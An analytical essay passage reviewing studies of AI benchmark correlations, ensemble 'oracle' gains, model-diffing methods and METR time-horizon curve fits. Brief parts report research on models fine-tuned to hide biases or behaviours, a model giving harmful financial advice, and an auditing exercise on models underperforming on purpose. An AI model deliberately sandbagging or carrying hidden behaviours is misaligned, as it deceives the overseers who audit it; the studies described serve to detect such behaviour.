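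Amin concludes from these residuals that Google's models are consistently reasoning-rich and Anthropic's are coding-rich on average. Amin also fits a separate line for each developer, with slopes ranging from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google, and interprets the variation as a difference in the quality of their training methods. Amin also claims that DeepSeek moved from reasoning to coding, with its residual falling from +11.2 to -4.7 over four releases, and that Anthropic swings towards coding and back, with the largest swing at Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose residual is -13.1.

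The overall correlation is reasonably robust. It stayed above 0.6 in every subset Amin tried, as expected given the general factor. The evidence for the claims about individual developers is much weaker.

### Do the residuals show specialisation?

The residuals are typically about 8.2 points in size, and Amin's 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 points on either side of the line, so the supposed swing of -13.1 lies inside it. Chance alone would put one or two of the 34 models outside the interval, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku, at -26.2, is outside. If the residuals followed a normal distribution, seven or eight models would cross the 10-point threshold for an excursion, and eight do. A residual of that size may still reflect a real difference between a model's coding and science scores, but it isn't unusual enough to show that the developer changed its priorities.

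The most important residual also comes from a wrong score. Amin gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a GPQA score of 74.1, but Anthropic's system card for the model gives 89.9. With that score, the residual changes from -13.1 to about +2.7, and the swing towards coding disappears. Anthropic's average residual moves from -6.9 to -4.7, which is within Amin's range for a balanced developer. The score of 74.1 also conflicts with the paper's statement that the GPQA scores of the top five coding models span 9.1 points, because with it they would span 20.2.

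Amin also gets the order of events wrong by describing Opus 4.6 as the recovery from Sonnet 4.6's swing towards coding. Opus 4.6 came first, since the system card for Sonnet 4.6 refers to it as already released.

Another doubtful entry is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which Amin lists at 70.3 on SWE-bench and 84.8 on GPQA. Vals AI's independent test results, on the page *Llama 4 Maverick 17B 128E Instruct FP8*, are 18.4 and 67.7. Differences in the test harness could explain part of the SWE-bench gap. With Vals AI's scores, the model's residual rises from +2.4 to about +11.9, which changes its classification from balanced to an excursion. Amin acknowledges that developers reported most of the scores themselves and that independent checks arrive late.

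The slopes depend heavily on single models. Amin's slope of 1.15 for Google is based on five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has a residual of -12.1. Without that model, the slope is 0.57, close to the overall slope of 0.51. But the claim that Google's models are consistently reasoning-rich holds only if Gemini 2.0 Flash is excluded. For DeepSeek, adding V4 Pro, released in April 2026, raises the slope from 0.23 to 0.32. With both changes, Google's slope is less than twice DeepSeek's, down from five times.

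V4 Pro also has a residual of +2.3, so DeepSeek's supposed move to coding had reversed by the time the paper came out. Amin attributed that move to pre-training, whose effects the paper describes as permanent, and Anthropic's swings to post-training, whose effects it describes as reversible. But the argument is circular, because Amin had no access to the training and inferred the cause from whether the change lasted.

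The weights probably did stay the same in one comparison. GPT-5.4 scored 84.2 on GPQA at its standard setting and 92.0 with more computation, a difference of 7.8 points. Amin concludes that computation alone can shift a model from coding towards reasoning. But both settings have the same SWE-bench score in the table, 77.2. If more computation also improved coding by 6 points, for example, the shift would fall from 7.8 to 4.7.

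Amin also tested whether the line could predict the scores of a developer left out of the fit. The average error for four developers was 9.2 points. Ignoring the coding score and always guessing the other developers' average GPQA score gives an error of about 10.5 points on the same table, so the line helps only a little. In a second test, five models released after the data set closed fell inside the prediction interval, but this test was easy to pass. For a model with 80% on SWE-bench, the interval runs from about 71% to 104%, so any GPQA score above about 71% would count as a success.

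The paper describes much of this in terms of physics, comparing pre-training to doping a material with impurities, post-training to applying an external field, and changes in the correlation to phase transitions. These comparisons add no evidence, and one of the formulas gives different results depending on whether scores are written as fractions or percentages. It puts the supposed boundary between phases at GPQA = √(0.513 × SWE). For a coding score of 80%, that is a GPQA score of 64% using fractions and 6.4% using percentages.

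### Amin's predictions

To Amin's credit, the paper makes seven predictions with criteria for success and failure. Three are due by December 2026. The easiest to check is that SWE-bench Verified will stop separating the best models. This prediction succeeds if the top five SWE-bench scores are within 2 points of each other while the same models' GPQA scores differ by more than 5, and it fails if the SWE-bench scores differ by more than 5.

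In March 2026, the top five coding scores in Amin's main group of models spanned 1.3 points. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6, and the top five scores in the paper's full table then spanned 7 points. The software vendor Morph (2026) lists scores of 95.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 85.2 for Claude Sonnet 5. If 95.0 remains the highest score, the prediction can succeed only if at least four other models score 93 or more, and it fails if the fifth-best score is below 90. Morph lists only Claude models, so its list can't show whether the prediction holds. Anthropic published no SWE-bench score for Claude Opus 5, and if developers stop reporting the benchmark, the top five may no longer include the best models.

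Of the other two predictions due in December, one is that scores on GPQA and IFEval, a test of following instructions, will have a correlation above 0.6 across at least eight models. Amin had IFEval scores for only four. The other is that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, will correlate more strongly with GPQA scores than with SWE-bench scores across at least ten models.

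The next two releases from DeepSeek and Google after May 2026 will test two predictions, that DeepSeek's will fall below the line and that Google's will be at least 3 points above it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which came out just before that window, was above the line, the opposite of the prediction for DeepSeek.

The last two predictions run into 2027. One is that the correlation between coding and science will stay above 0.5 until at least May of that year. This may well come true, but it would not rule out a trade-off between the two skills.

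### How a positive correlation can hide a trade-off

The trade-off claim is about what a developer can achieve with a given budget and given techniques. Amin's models span 21 months. If training costs grew about fivefold a year, the largest models at the end cost about 17 times as much to train as the largest at the start. Methods also improved. More money and better methods can raise both scores, even if every developer has to trade one score for the other at any one time.

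The table shows this with invented scores for nine models. Each pair gives coding first and science second.

| Budget | Coding specialist | Balanced | Science specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50, 30 | 40, 40 | 30, 50 |
| Medium | 70, 50 | 60, 60 | 50, 70 |
| Large | 90, 70 | 80, 80 | 70, 90 |

In every row, the science score falls by one point for each point gained in coding, so the correlation is -1. Across all nine models, it is +0.6. Principal component analysis would find a first component with equal positive weights and 80% of the variance, which looks like a strong general factor. But a developer in the table can improve one skill without lowering the other only if its budget grows.

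The same correlation could also arise without a trade-off, if larger budgets raised both scores and the rest of the variation were chance. So a correlation across models with different budgets is not evidence for or against a trade-off. Comparing one developer's releases doesn't solve the problem, because the developer's budget and methods also change between versions.

Comparing models of similar strength is a partial remedy. Amin's table has 17 entries with SWE-bench scores above 74. With the correct GPQA score for Sonnet 4.6, the correlation among them is about 0.5. That is lower than for the whole table, as expected with a narrower range of scores, but it gives no sign of a steep trade-off. These models still differ in size, age and computation used per answer.

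Ideally, researchers would compare models with the same training budget, methods and computation per answer. Even then, scores on two tests might correlate positively because a more skilled developer does better on both, while other developers' models fall short of the best achievable combination of scores. The cleanest data would come from one developer training several models on identical budgets and varying only the mixture of tasks. For example, giving 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training to code would show how much science scores fall for each gain in coding. Repeating this with larger budgets and newer methods would test whether that loss grows as techniques mature.

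Developers run experiments like this to choose their training data, but rarely publish the results for their largest models. Subtracting a model's general capability from its scores and correlating what is left is an unreliable substitute, because the subtraction itself can create an apparent trade-off. If general capability is the average of two scores, a model that is 5 points above its average on one test must be 5 points below it on the other, whatever the cause.

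### Why a group of models beats its best member

Models can specialise in ways that show up on individual questions but not in total scores. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. It estimated how well an "oracle" would do by sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. The paper's "capability frontier" is the best accuracy that choosing between models in this way can achieve at each cost, not a trade-off between skills within a single model.

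The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4% accuracy, and the oracle averaged 88.8%. If one ability determined every result, the strongest model would have the best chance on every question, and choosing another would not improve accuracy. The 6.4-point gain is a rough measure of specialisation within benchmarks. It was largest in medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 70.5% to 86.4%, and was 13 points on a difficult programming test. So two models with the same coding score may succeed on different coding problems.

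An estimate like this has to allow for luck. If two identical models each have an even chance on a question, at least one will be right 75% of the time, but choosing between them in advance can't beat 50%. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this effect, which had inflated the oracle's average accuracy by only about half a point. They acknowledge that ten runs leave some uncertainty in the correction.

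The paper's headline figures are less useful. It reports that the oracle reduces errors by 54%, but this is the average of the percentage reductions on the 16 benchmarks. Scores on several of those benchmarks are already close to the maximum, so a small gain removes most of the remaining errors. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%.

The paper's title claims that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The 82% is another average reduction in errors, and it assumes that a free and perfect judge picks the best of 210 answers to each question, ten from each of 21 models. GPQA questions have four choices, so 210 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer, and the perfect score reported for this set-up reveals little about the models. Generating the answers also cost about 55 times as much as using the best single model.

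The more modest result is good evidence that models have different strengths, but not that having one strength caused a model to lack another. Two developers may have used different training data, and a single model trained on both sets might do as well as their two models combined. The group also has the combined training budgets and storage of 21 models, so its advantage over its best member doesn't show what one model could achieve with one budget.

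Specialisation matters to anyone choosing models. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that a model with weak overall performance can be worth keeping for the few tasks on which it is best, while a strong one may add little that others can't do.

The oracle method could also test the claim that new versions differ from old ones more than they surpass them. A tester would measure how much the new version's score rises when the oracle can also choose the old version's answers. In the earlier example with 500 questions, about ten of the new version's losses were not due to chance, so the old version would add about 2 percentage points. Growth in that figure from one release to the next, while overall scores barely rose, would support the claim. But the result would apply only to the kinds of question in the test, and a new version may have changed in ways that no existing benchmark measures.

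## Searching for differences nobody thought to test

A fixed test can only detect changes in what it measures, which is why OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. A developer can add a test after each surprise, but the next surprise may involve a behavior that the tests still don't cover.

Whether a test finds a difference can also depend on the form of the answer it examines. Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, by editing its weights. On a personality test that looks only at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word, the edited model hardly differed from the original. But in free writing, the edited model often brought up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania.

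In model diffing, researchers compare two models first and decide afterwards what to measure. Some methods need only the models' answers, which anyone can collect from a commercial service. Others need the probability of each possible next word or a record of the models' internal activity, so outsiders can usually apply them only to open models.

Any two sets of answers differ in many ways, even if the same model wrote both. A search that doesn't start from a list of differences to test will therefore always find some, and researchers have to check whether those differences also appear in new answers.

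### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The method that Pope and colleagues developed has six steps:

1. Sort a large collection of prompts into groups by subject.
2. Have both models answer every prompt, and set some of the prompts aside for testing.
3. Give a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and ask it to describe a difference between the two models.
4. Show a judge, also a language model, this description and a single answer from the prompts set aside, without revealing which model wrote it. The judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.
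5. Check whether the scores separate the two models' answers better than chance would, and correct for the number of descriptions tested.
6. Summarise the descriptions that pass into a few themes.

A description's strength is its AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random answer from the new model as more typical of the new model than a random answer from the old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the judge separates the two models' answers perfectly.

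The correction in step 5 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each description has a p-value, the probability that chance alone would separate the answers at least as well. The researcher ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p-value at rank k ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

All descriptions up to that rank pass. If only one of 135 descriptions passes, its p-value must be 0.00037 or less, but if 41 pass, the 41st-smallest p-value can be as high as 0.015. On average, at most about 5% of the descriptions that pass are false discoveries. Without a correction, testing 135 descriptions of two identical models would produce about seven false discoveries.

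To test the method on a known change, Pope and colleagues instructed a copy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They searched for each persona in 35 groups of prompts about other traits, and repeated the search four times. At least one description identified the persona in every run, and on average 65% of the groups produced such a description. This was a fairly easy test, because such an instruction affects nearly every answer. The descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94, well above the AUCs for the real changes they studied next.

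There were three of these. One was the model with ten edited facts. Another was a Llama model that had learned to reason from examples written by DeepSeek's R1, a process called distillation. The third was a Llama 2 model that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Personality prompts (of 135) | Text openings designed to draw out stereotypes (of 50) | Questions about common misconceptions (of 15) |
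|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Finding zero differences there is reassuring, since a method that always produced false differences would have produced some. On the text openings, the model trained to forget Harry Potter more often left answers blank, gave vague ones or got facts wrong. The effect was mild, with no AUC above 0.644, but it is a real loss outside the subject the training was meant to remove.

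Pope and colleagues interpret the number of differences as a measure of the size of each change, and they rank distillation as the largest. But distillation produced the most differences only on the personality prompts. On the text openings, editing ten facts produced more differences than distillation did, with a similar average AUC. So the number of differences depends heavily on the prompts.

After distillation, the model stayed on topic, said that it was an AI without personal goals, and rejected harmful or deceptive behaviour more consistently. Pope and colleagues suggest that distillation transferred some of R1's training in good conduct along with its reasoning. But they describe the original model as a base model. If it had received no post-training, almost any training on an assistant's answers would have taught it to stay on topic and call itself an AI. Comparing the distilled model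 with Meta's own assistant version of Llama would show which changes were specific to distillation.

A description that passes may also be wrong in some details, because it can combine several traits when only one of them helps the judge. Pope and colleagues therefore treat these descriptions as signs of a difference, to follow up with targeted tests. Each description costs about nine cents, so all 200 in the table's three sets of prompts would cost about $18 for each change.

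### A simple method against a feature-based one

Language models may not be the best tool for noticing differences in text. An alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down a model's internal activity into patterns called "features". Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a table or a refusal. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches.

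In the simple method, a language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. In the feature-based method, a separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers, and the researchers look for features that are active more often on one set than on the other. These are features of the reader, so neither method uses the internals of the models being compared.

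Both methods worked from answers to 1,000 real user prompts. Kempf and colleagues then tested each description on 500 new prompts with two measures:

frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the predicted model shows it more / prompts where the behaviour appears

The methods did about equally well on both measures and on ratings of how interesting their findings were, but the simple method usually gave more useful descriptions. In a comparison of two revisions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the simple method found that the newer preview used tables to organise information, while the feature-based method found more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. The researchers confirmed the change by counting the share of answers with a table, which had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share with formatted equations had risen from 5.2%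 to 11.1%. Google's documentation mentioned neither change.

Kempf and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it encouraged harmful actions. The description was 100% accurate, but the behaviour appeared on only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). Only the simple method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

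Rare behaviours like the harmful advice are easy to miss. If 3.4% of a new model's answers are harmful and none of the old model's are, someone who reads 20 pairs of answers has about an even chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.966²⁰ = 0.50). Even a perfect description of the difference would have an AUC of only 0.517, because the other 96.6% of the new model's answers would look just like the old model's. The weakest descriptions that passed in the study by Pope and colleagues had AUCs of about 0.57 to 0.62. In this simplified case, reaching 0.57 would require the behaviour in about 14% of answers. Advice that is rarely harmful overall may often be harmful when the question is about investments, so grouping prompts by subject helps, but only if the prompts include such questions.

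### Letting a language model ask the questions

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that searches for differences between two models. The agent is itself a language model. It sends prompts to both models, compares up to five answers from each, and chooses its next prompt to follow up on any difference it suspects. It has at most ten turns and is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. The researchers ran it 50 times per pair of models, each time from a different opening prompt.

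When a prompt asked for an exact number of words or characters, Gemini 3 Flash always complied, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed the target or wrote in fragments. But when the agent asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, the newer model wrote only about men, many of them named Elias Thorne, while the older one varied both the names and the sex of its heroes. This gain in precision and loss of variety is the kind of change we would expect if models trade one capability for another, but it is unknown whether the same training produced both.

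Other differences are neither gains nor losses. When asked for a fast program to compute Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose different algorithms, both fast. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added the number of a suicide helpline when it refused requests about weapons or severe violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the prompt mentioned self-harm.

These examples don't show how common gains and losses are. Another Gemini model picked the three most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair, and the researchers spot-checked the results instead of testing each one on a large new sample.

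Google DeepMind tested how often the agent raised false alarms by having it compare a model with itself. False alarms were generally rare, and Google DeepMind expects that a second agent used only to check the first one's findings would reduce them substantially.

The researchers also planted behaviours for the agent to find, such as replying in French whenever a prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent was better at identifying the behaviours than their triggers. In one case it found that British spelling appeared in answers to English prompts, but missed that the language of the prompt was the trigger. A company that learns that a new version sometimes changes its spelling also needs to know when this happens.

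For subtler behaviours, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, the agent almost always did better with two models to compare than with one. An agent with only one model has no standard for what is normal. When the change was in how a model indented Python code, the single-model agent instead reported that the model named nearly every dog and cat Barnaby, which may well have been true but was not the change.

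One failure involved a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The agent found that this model gave shorter answers with less formatting and no longer identified itself as an AI in conversations about safety, but it never found the assumption about the user. Kempf and colleagues had tried their two methods on the same model and missed it too. When they investigated, they found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to their prompts.

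Google DeepMind blames the fine-tuned model's many side effects, which hid the intended difference behind more obvious ones. That explanation is reasonable, but the method could have the same problem with a commercial release, which also combines many changes. The agent could have asked what to wear to a wedding, the kind of question that reveals the assumption, but nothing led it to try that question.

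### Comparing predictions

A model's answer shows only the words it produced, but the probabilities behind the answer also show how likely other words were. Comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the same text can reveal which model predicts it better, and predicting text is the task of pre-training.

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for kinds of text on which one model does better than another. They ran pairs of models on about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and academic papers, and recorded the probability each model gave to every word. A sparse autoencoder then grouped words that appeared in similar contexts and had similar gaps in probability between the two models. They kept only the groups with a large gap and used a language model to label them.

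The usual overall measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.9, and its chat version had 13.9, so post-training had made the model considerably worse at its original task of predicting text. Yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 groups of text that separated the two, including many conversational phrases and common expressions. The base model was better at archival formatting and attributing sources. Post-training therefore brought both gains and losses, and the developer had good reason to accept the losses, since few users need a chatbot to continue an archive.

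Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B, two models from different developers, had almost the same perplexity, but this kind of comparison produced the most groups. Many were trivial, such as tabs, commas and quotation marks. The number of groups is also a poor measure of their importance, because one group may cover a handful of words and another a whole style of writing.

Differences in prediction partly carry over to what models write. Tjuatja and Neubig compared the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2. They picked eight strings, such as tabs and web addresses, that one model predicted better than the other, and had both models write freely. For six of the eight, the model that predicted the string better also used it significantly more often.

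### Comparing internal activity

Two models may give the same answer for different reasons, and some behaviours appear only in situations that nobody tests. Looking inside the models might reveal such differences without a prompt that triggers them. But the insides are hard to compare, because models trained separately represent the same idea with different patterns of activity.

A crosscoder deals with this by learning one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has a strength f, which the models share, and a direction in each model's activity, a for model A and b for model B. The program learns features that reconstruct both models' activity on the same text:

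activity in A ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + ...

activity in B ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + ...

If a feature belongs only to model A, its b should have length zero. A standard crosscoder rarely learns a b that short, because it can usually reduce its total error by using a feature for both models. For example, when Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama still typically had a direction in Qwen about an eighth as long as the one in Llama.

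Their remedy, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's directions there at exactly zero. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation. In a simulation with 102 known concepts that belonged to only one model, the new crosscoder found more of them than a standard one but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

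They then applied the method to two pairs of open models and found several features that correspond to clear differences in behaviour:

- **Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek model:** agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.
- **Llama 3.1 8B:** claims of American superiority.
- **OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B:** refusal to reproduce copyrighted material.

To test whether a feature controls a behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened it while the model was answering, a technique called steering. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the killings in Tiananmen Square, but it gave a more truthful account when they weakened the party feature and produced propaganda when they strengthened it. When they strengthened the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing to recite lyrics but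 mostly invented them, so steering did not reveal a hidden ability to quote accurately.

Of these three discoveries, only the difference in copyright refusals surprised Jiralerspong and Bricken. They had expected the political features from earlier research, although Anthropic presents the party feature as the kind of unknown that ordinary tests miss.

Most features in the reserved sections had no meaningful effect on behaviour, so people or other models have to sort through thousands of candidates. The results also depend on the random starting point of training. The party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, lists this kind of instability among the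 known problems of sparse autoencoders, which crosscoders build on.

A feature can appear in only one model even when the other has the same knowledge or skill. Llama can contain information about the Communist Party's positions without representing it the way Qwen does. Crosscoders are therefore poorly suited to finding lost capabilities, because a skill could seem to disappear when the new version just represents it differently.

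Anthropic suggests that the tool might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy if OpenAI had compared the update with the previous version. Nobody has tested this, and Anthropic had not yet used the tool on its most advanced models. There is also reason to doubt it, because in preliminary experiments Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble comparing models with fine-tuned versions of themselves. An update to an existing model resembles that case more than it resembles a comparison of Llama with Qwen.

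### Traces of narrow training

A simpler approach for closely related models is to subtract one model's activity from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* for 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens. They translated this average difference into words and used it for steering. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with cooking.

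An agent with this information and five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The study also links a trace to a loss of capability. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned models' activity along this direction with the original models' activity, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training examples, but two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. Training on one subject had biased these models towards it whatever the text was about, which helped on that subject and did some harm elsewhere. This is the pattern of conflicting updates, and here too the harm was avoidable. Mixing ordinary text into the training greatly weakened the trace, though in some models it also weakened the new knowledge.

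But that remedy defeats the detection method, because the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject once half of the training data was ordinary text. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, so the 91% figure is weak evidence about commercial releases, whose training covers many subjects.

A newer method copes better with mixed data and needs less access. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, they find the tokens whose scores have risen most:

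change for a token = score in the fine-tuned model - score in the original

They then count which tokens come up most often. If "cake" keeps rising in texts about other subjects, the training data probably included text about cakes, even if the model never writes the word. The method found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as training text. On models in which researchers had planted hidden biases, one pass produced tokens related to only about a third of the biases, though that would still give an auditor a good start. The method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

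### When a difference is a loss

These methods are good at finding changes in format, length, tone, refusals and favourite words, because such changes appear in many answers and are easy to recognise. A loss of skill is harder to see, since a new version that gets three more proofs wrong in every hundred may write answers that look exactly like the old ones. The judge in Pope and colleagues' method decides which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer is right, so it would miss the decline unless the mistakes had something recognisable in common.

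Auditors also struggle to find deliberately hidden weaknesses. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which a team had to work out which of five models were underperforming on purpose, and on which tests. The team classified only one of the five correctly.

Some findings do point to a loss. Using their simple method, Kempf and colleagues reported that the Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman invented more facts. The judge found a difference in invented facts on 26.5% of the 500 test prompts, and the fine-tuned model invented more in 72% of those cases. That is about 95 prompts against 37, a gap far larger than chance would explain. But the judge was a language model and may not have known the facts, so the next step would be to test both versions on questions with known answers.

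The cause of a difference is usually even less certain. The ten edits must have caused the drift to Albania, since nothing else changed, but we can't be as sure of the cause when comparing Gemini versions. Steering can show that a feature produces refusals, but it doesn't show where the feature came from, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether a developer trained it deliberately or it arose from the data.

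A long list of differences found by model diffing is not evidence that new versions differ from old ones more than they improve on them, because the length of the list depends on the prompts, the method and the threshold for reporting. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 differ in many ways but perform almost equally well, and two versions of a model could differ just as much even if one were far better.

Researchers would have to find out which differences people consider improvements. *VibeCheck* (2024), an early method that also uses a language model to describe how two models' answers differ, tests how well the traits it finds predict which model wrote an answer and which answer people prefer. It runs this test on prompts it didn't use to find the traits. Pope and colleagues criticise it for lacking rigorous statistical validation, but their own method doesn't measure preference.

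Combining the two would allow a direct test. For each new release, researchers could search for differences from the previous one, confirm them on new prompts, and ask people to choose between the answers without knowing which version wrote which. For differences in skill, they could instead check whether the answers are correct. If early releases beat their predecessors on most of the differences and later ones on only about half, new versions would increasingly be different without being better. None of these studies has followed a series of releases this way.

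## Curves fitted to the record of progress

Researchers fit curves to several years of measurements to find out whether general progress is levelling off. Much of the dispute concerns METR's time horizons, which now exist in two versions. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated many of its figures (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The table gives some of the horizons in minutes, with METR's error ranges in brackets.

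| Model | Released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | Not in the January release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

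METR fits an exponential to these figures, with a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the recent doubling time by almost a fifth, although the two estimates also cover slightly different models.

### When a sigmoid becomes visible

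Every logistic curve has a matching exponential, which it follows almost exactly at the start. For a curve with ceiling K, rate r and inflection point t0, this is

e(t) = K × exp(r(t - t0))

Dividing the logistic curve h(t) by this exponential gives

h(t) / e(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(t - t0))) = 1 - h(t)/K

The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential therefore equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. The table shows how late the gap becomes noticeable if the exponential doubles every 131 days, which is METR's estimate for models released since 2023.

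| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.4 years |
| 10% | 10% | 14 months |
| 25% | 25% | 7 months |
| 50% | 50% | None |

METR's range for GPT-5 on the new tasks, 117 to 480 minutes, runs from 45% below the estimate to 124% above it. One measurement with that much uncertainty can't reveal a gap of 10% or 25%. The gap wouldn't reach 45% until about five weeks before the inflection point.

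Several models together are more informative than one. They also attempt the same tasks, and an unusually easy set raises all their horizons, so comparisons between models are more precise than their separate ranges suggest. But researchers have to estimate the matching exponential from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential can fit the beginning of the bend.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, shows the problem in METR's own results. It fits four curves to the new task data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The horizon grows exponentially in one, faster than exponentially in two, and levels off in the fourth. The average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual result, called the Brier score, is 0.067 for all four. But the curve that levels off almost never reaches tasks that take a person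 a month, while the other three eventually do. A commenter from METR suggested that data going back to 2019 would separate the curves better. The author added those data, and the curves still fitted about equally well.

METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. The first is that growth has shown no sign of slowing, but this can't rule out a ceiling far above the data. The second is that with data from only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. This second reason is sound, and it means that fitted ceilings aren't very reliable.

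### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the bend had already appeared. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, used METR's old figures for 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. To compare it with METR's exponential, they used the mean squared error:

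error = sum over models of (predicted horizon - measured horizon)² / number of models

The sigmoid's error was 27.37 and the exponential's was 339.93, which looks like a decisive win for the sigmoid.

Measuring error in minutes gives the early models almost no weight. A curve that predicted a horizon of zero for GPT-4 would miss by 5.4 minutes and add 29 to the sum of squared errors, while a 20% miss on GPT-5.1 Codex Max would add about 1,200. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon instead, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for both models.

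The exponential's error is also small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Its mean squared error of 339.93 over 15 models corresponds to a total of about 5,100, which missing a single model by 71 minutes would be enough to produce. METR's range for GPT-5.1 Codex Max alone is 330 minutes wide.

The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers chose the sigmoid to minimise this particular error, while METR chose its exponential to minimise a different one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison "not fair". Even a fair comparison would favour the sigmoid, because it has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two. A sigmoid with a high enough ceiling is indistinguishable from an exponential, so it can always fit the same data at least as well. A lower error on past data is therefore not enough to show that a ceiling exists.

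The best test of the fitted curve is to compare it with later results. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can estimate where this one levels off. On the old tasks, METR put o3 at 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 at 109 minutes in July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or nearly three and a half hours.

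Such a curve fits the early models badly. If it passes close to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, less than a tenth of what METR measured. This mismatch adds very little to the curve's error when the error is measured in minutes.

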